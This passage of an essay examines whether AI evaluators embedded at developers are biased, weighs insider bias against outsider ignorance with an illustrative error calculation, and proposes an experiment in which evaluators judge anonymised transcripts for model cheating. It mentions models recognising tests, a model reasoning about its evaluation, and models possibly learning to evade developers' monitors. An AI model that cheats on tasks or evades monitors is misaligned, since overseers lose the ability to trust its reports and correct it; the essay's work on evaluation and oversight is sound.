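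METR's record doesn't suggest simple alarmism. It criticized the argument that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but still agreed with the conclusion. It also found a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reports its team had not expected. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI and called the finding unsurprising, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate METR's surprise. When a result contradicts evaluators' expectations, that is some evidence that the data influenced them.

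We also can't tell whether an evaluator is biased by asking whether a finding sounds bad for the developer. A finding that the pace of progress has doubled frightens people who think AI is moving too fast, but it might please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

Opposing motives may not cancel out within one person. Among the audit managers Blay studied, the fear of lawsuits did not exactly offset the fear of losing a client. Several evaluators at one company might balance one another's biases better, if they examine the same question and have different sympathies. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks, so they will rarely check one another's answers. If they share an outlook, their agreement would also be weaker evidence than it seems.

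The best argument for embedded evaluation is that access may remove more error than familiarity adds. Suppose an evaluator estimates what share of a model's misbehaviour the developer's monitors catch. An outsider has no bias, but knows so little that his estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points in either direction. An insider's estimates favour the developer by 5 points on average and scatter around that by 8. The usual way to combine the two is

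typical error = √(bias² + scatter²)

which gives 20 points for the outsider and √(25 + 64), or about 9.4, for the insider. The insider's bias would have to exceed 18 points before the outsider did better on a single estimate.

Averaging many evaluations shrinks the insiders' advantage, because it reduces scatter but not a shared bias. Over 16 independent estimates, the outsiders' average would typically be off by 5 points and the insiders' by 5.4. Deep access is therefore most valuable for a decision about a single model, and bias matters more when a regulator is assessing the whole industry.

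These numbers are invented, but METR's experience suggests that the error from ignorance can be large. During the November assessment, METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several times as it received more detailed information. Models' ability to recognise a test, which Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness, is also a problem for outside testing. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and METR concluded that outsiders cannot check whether models are learning to evade a company's monitors.

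### Testing evaluators for bias

Researchers could adapt the experiment with forensic experts for AI evaluators. They would collect perhaps 20 transcripts of models at work, remove the names of the models and developers, and ask evaluators to judge whether the model had cheated in each. Most transcripts should be ambiguous. In a few, the researchers would plant or rule out cheating so that they knew the right answer.

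Every evaluator would receive the same transcripts and instructions. The researchers would tell a random third that the developer had commissioned the work, tell another third that a foundation worried about AI risk had commissioned it, and tell the rest nothing about a sponsor. The third group would help show which side was biased, something the 2010 experiment on auditors could not do. To avoid deceiving anyone, a developer and a foundation could each actually commission part of the study.

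For each transcript, the evaluators would privately state the probability that the model had cheated, and they would earn more for accuracy on transcripts where the answer is known. They would then write a public verdict. If the developer's evaluators reported less cheating than the others but gave the same private probabilities, they would be reporting less cheating than they believed had occurred. If their private probabilities were lower too, the sponsor would have influenced what they believed. The foundation's group would show whether evaluators are biased toward finding cheating when their sponsor fears the technology.

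The main obstacle to the study is the number of people it would need. Suppose evaluators with no sponsor call half of the ambiguous runs cheating, and naming the developer as sponsor lowers that to 42 percent, the same gap as among the Big Four auditors. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would require about 605 independent judgments per group. But one person's judgments are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If the correlation between them were 0.1 and each person judged 20 ambiguous runs, each group would need about 88 people, or 264 across the three groups. Researchers might have to recruit machine-learning engineers as well as specialists. Alternatively, each evaluator could judge some transcripts for every sponsor, which would take far fewer people but make the purpose of the study easier to guess.

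Seeing a sponsor's name on a set of instructions is also a weak substitute for working alongside the developer's staff for months. METR could study the effect of closeness more directly by having its embedded team and colleagues who have never worked at the developer judge the same anonymous transcripts. The embedded team would know more about the systems, so a difference between the groups could reflect knowledge as well as sympathy. The cases with known answers would help separate the two, because better knowledge should help the team judge both honest runs and cheating more accurately, while sympathy would make it miss cheating in particular.
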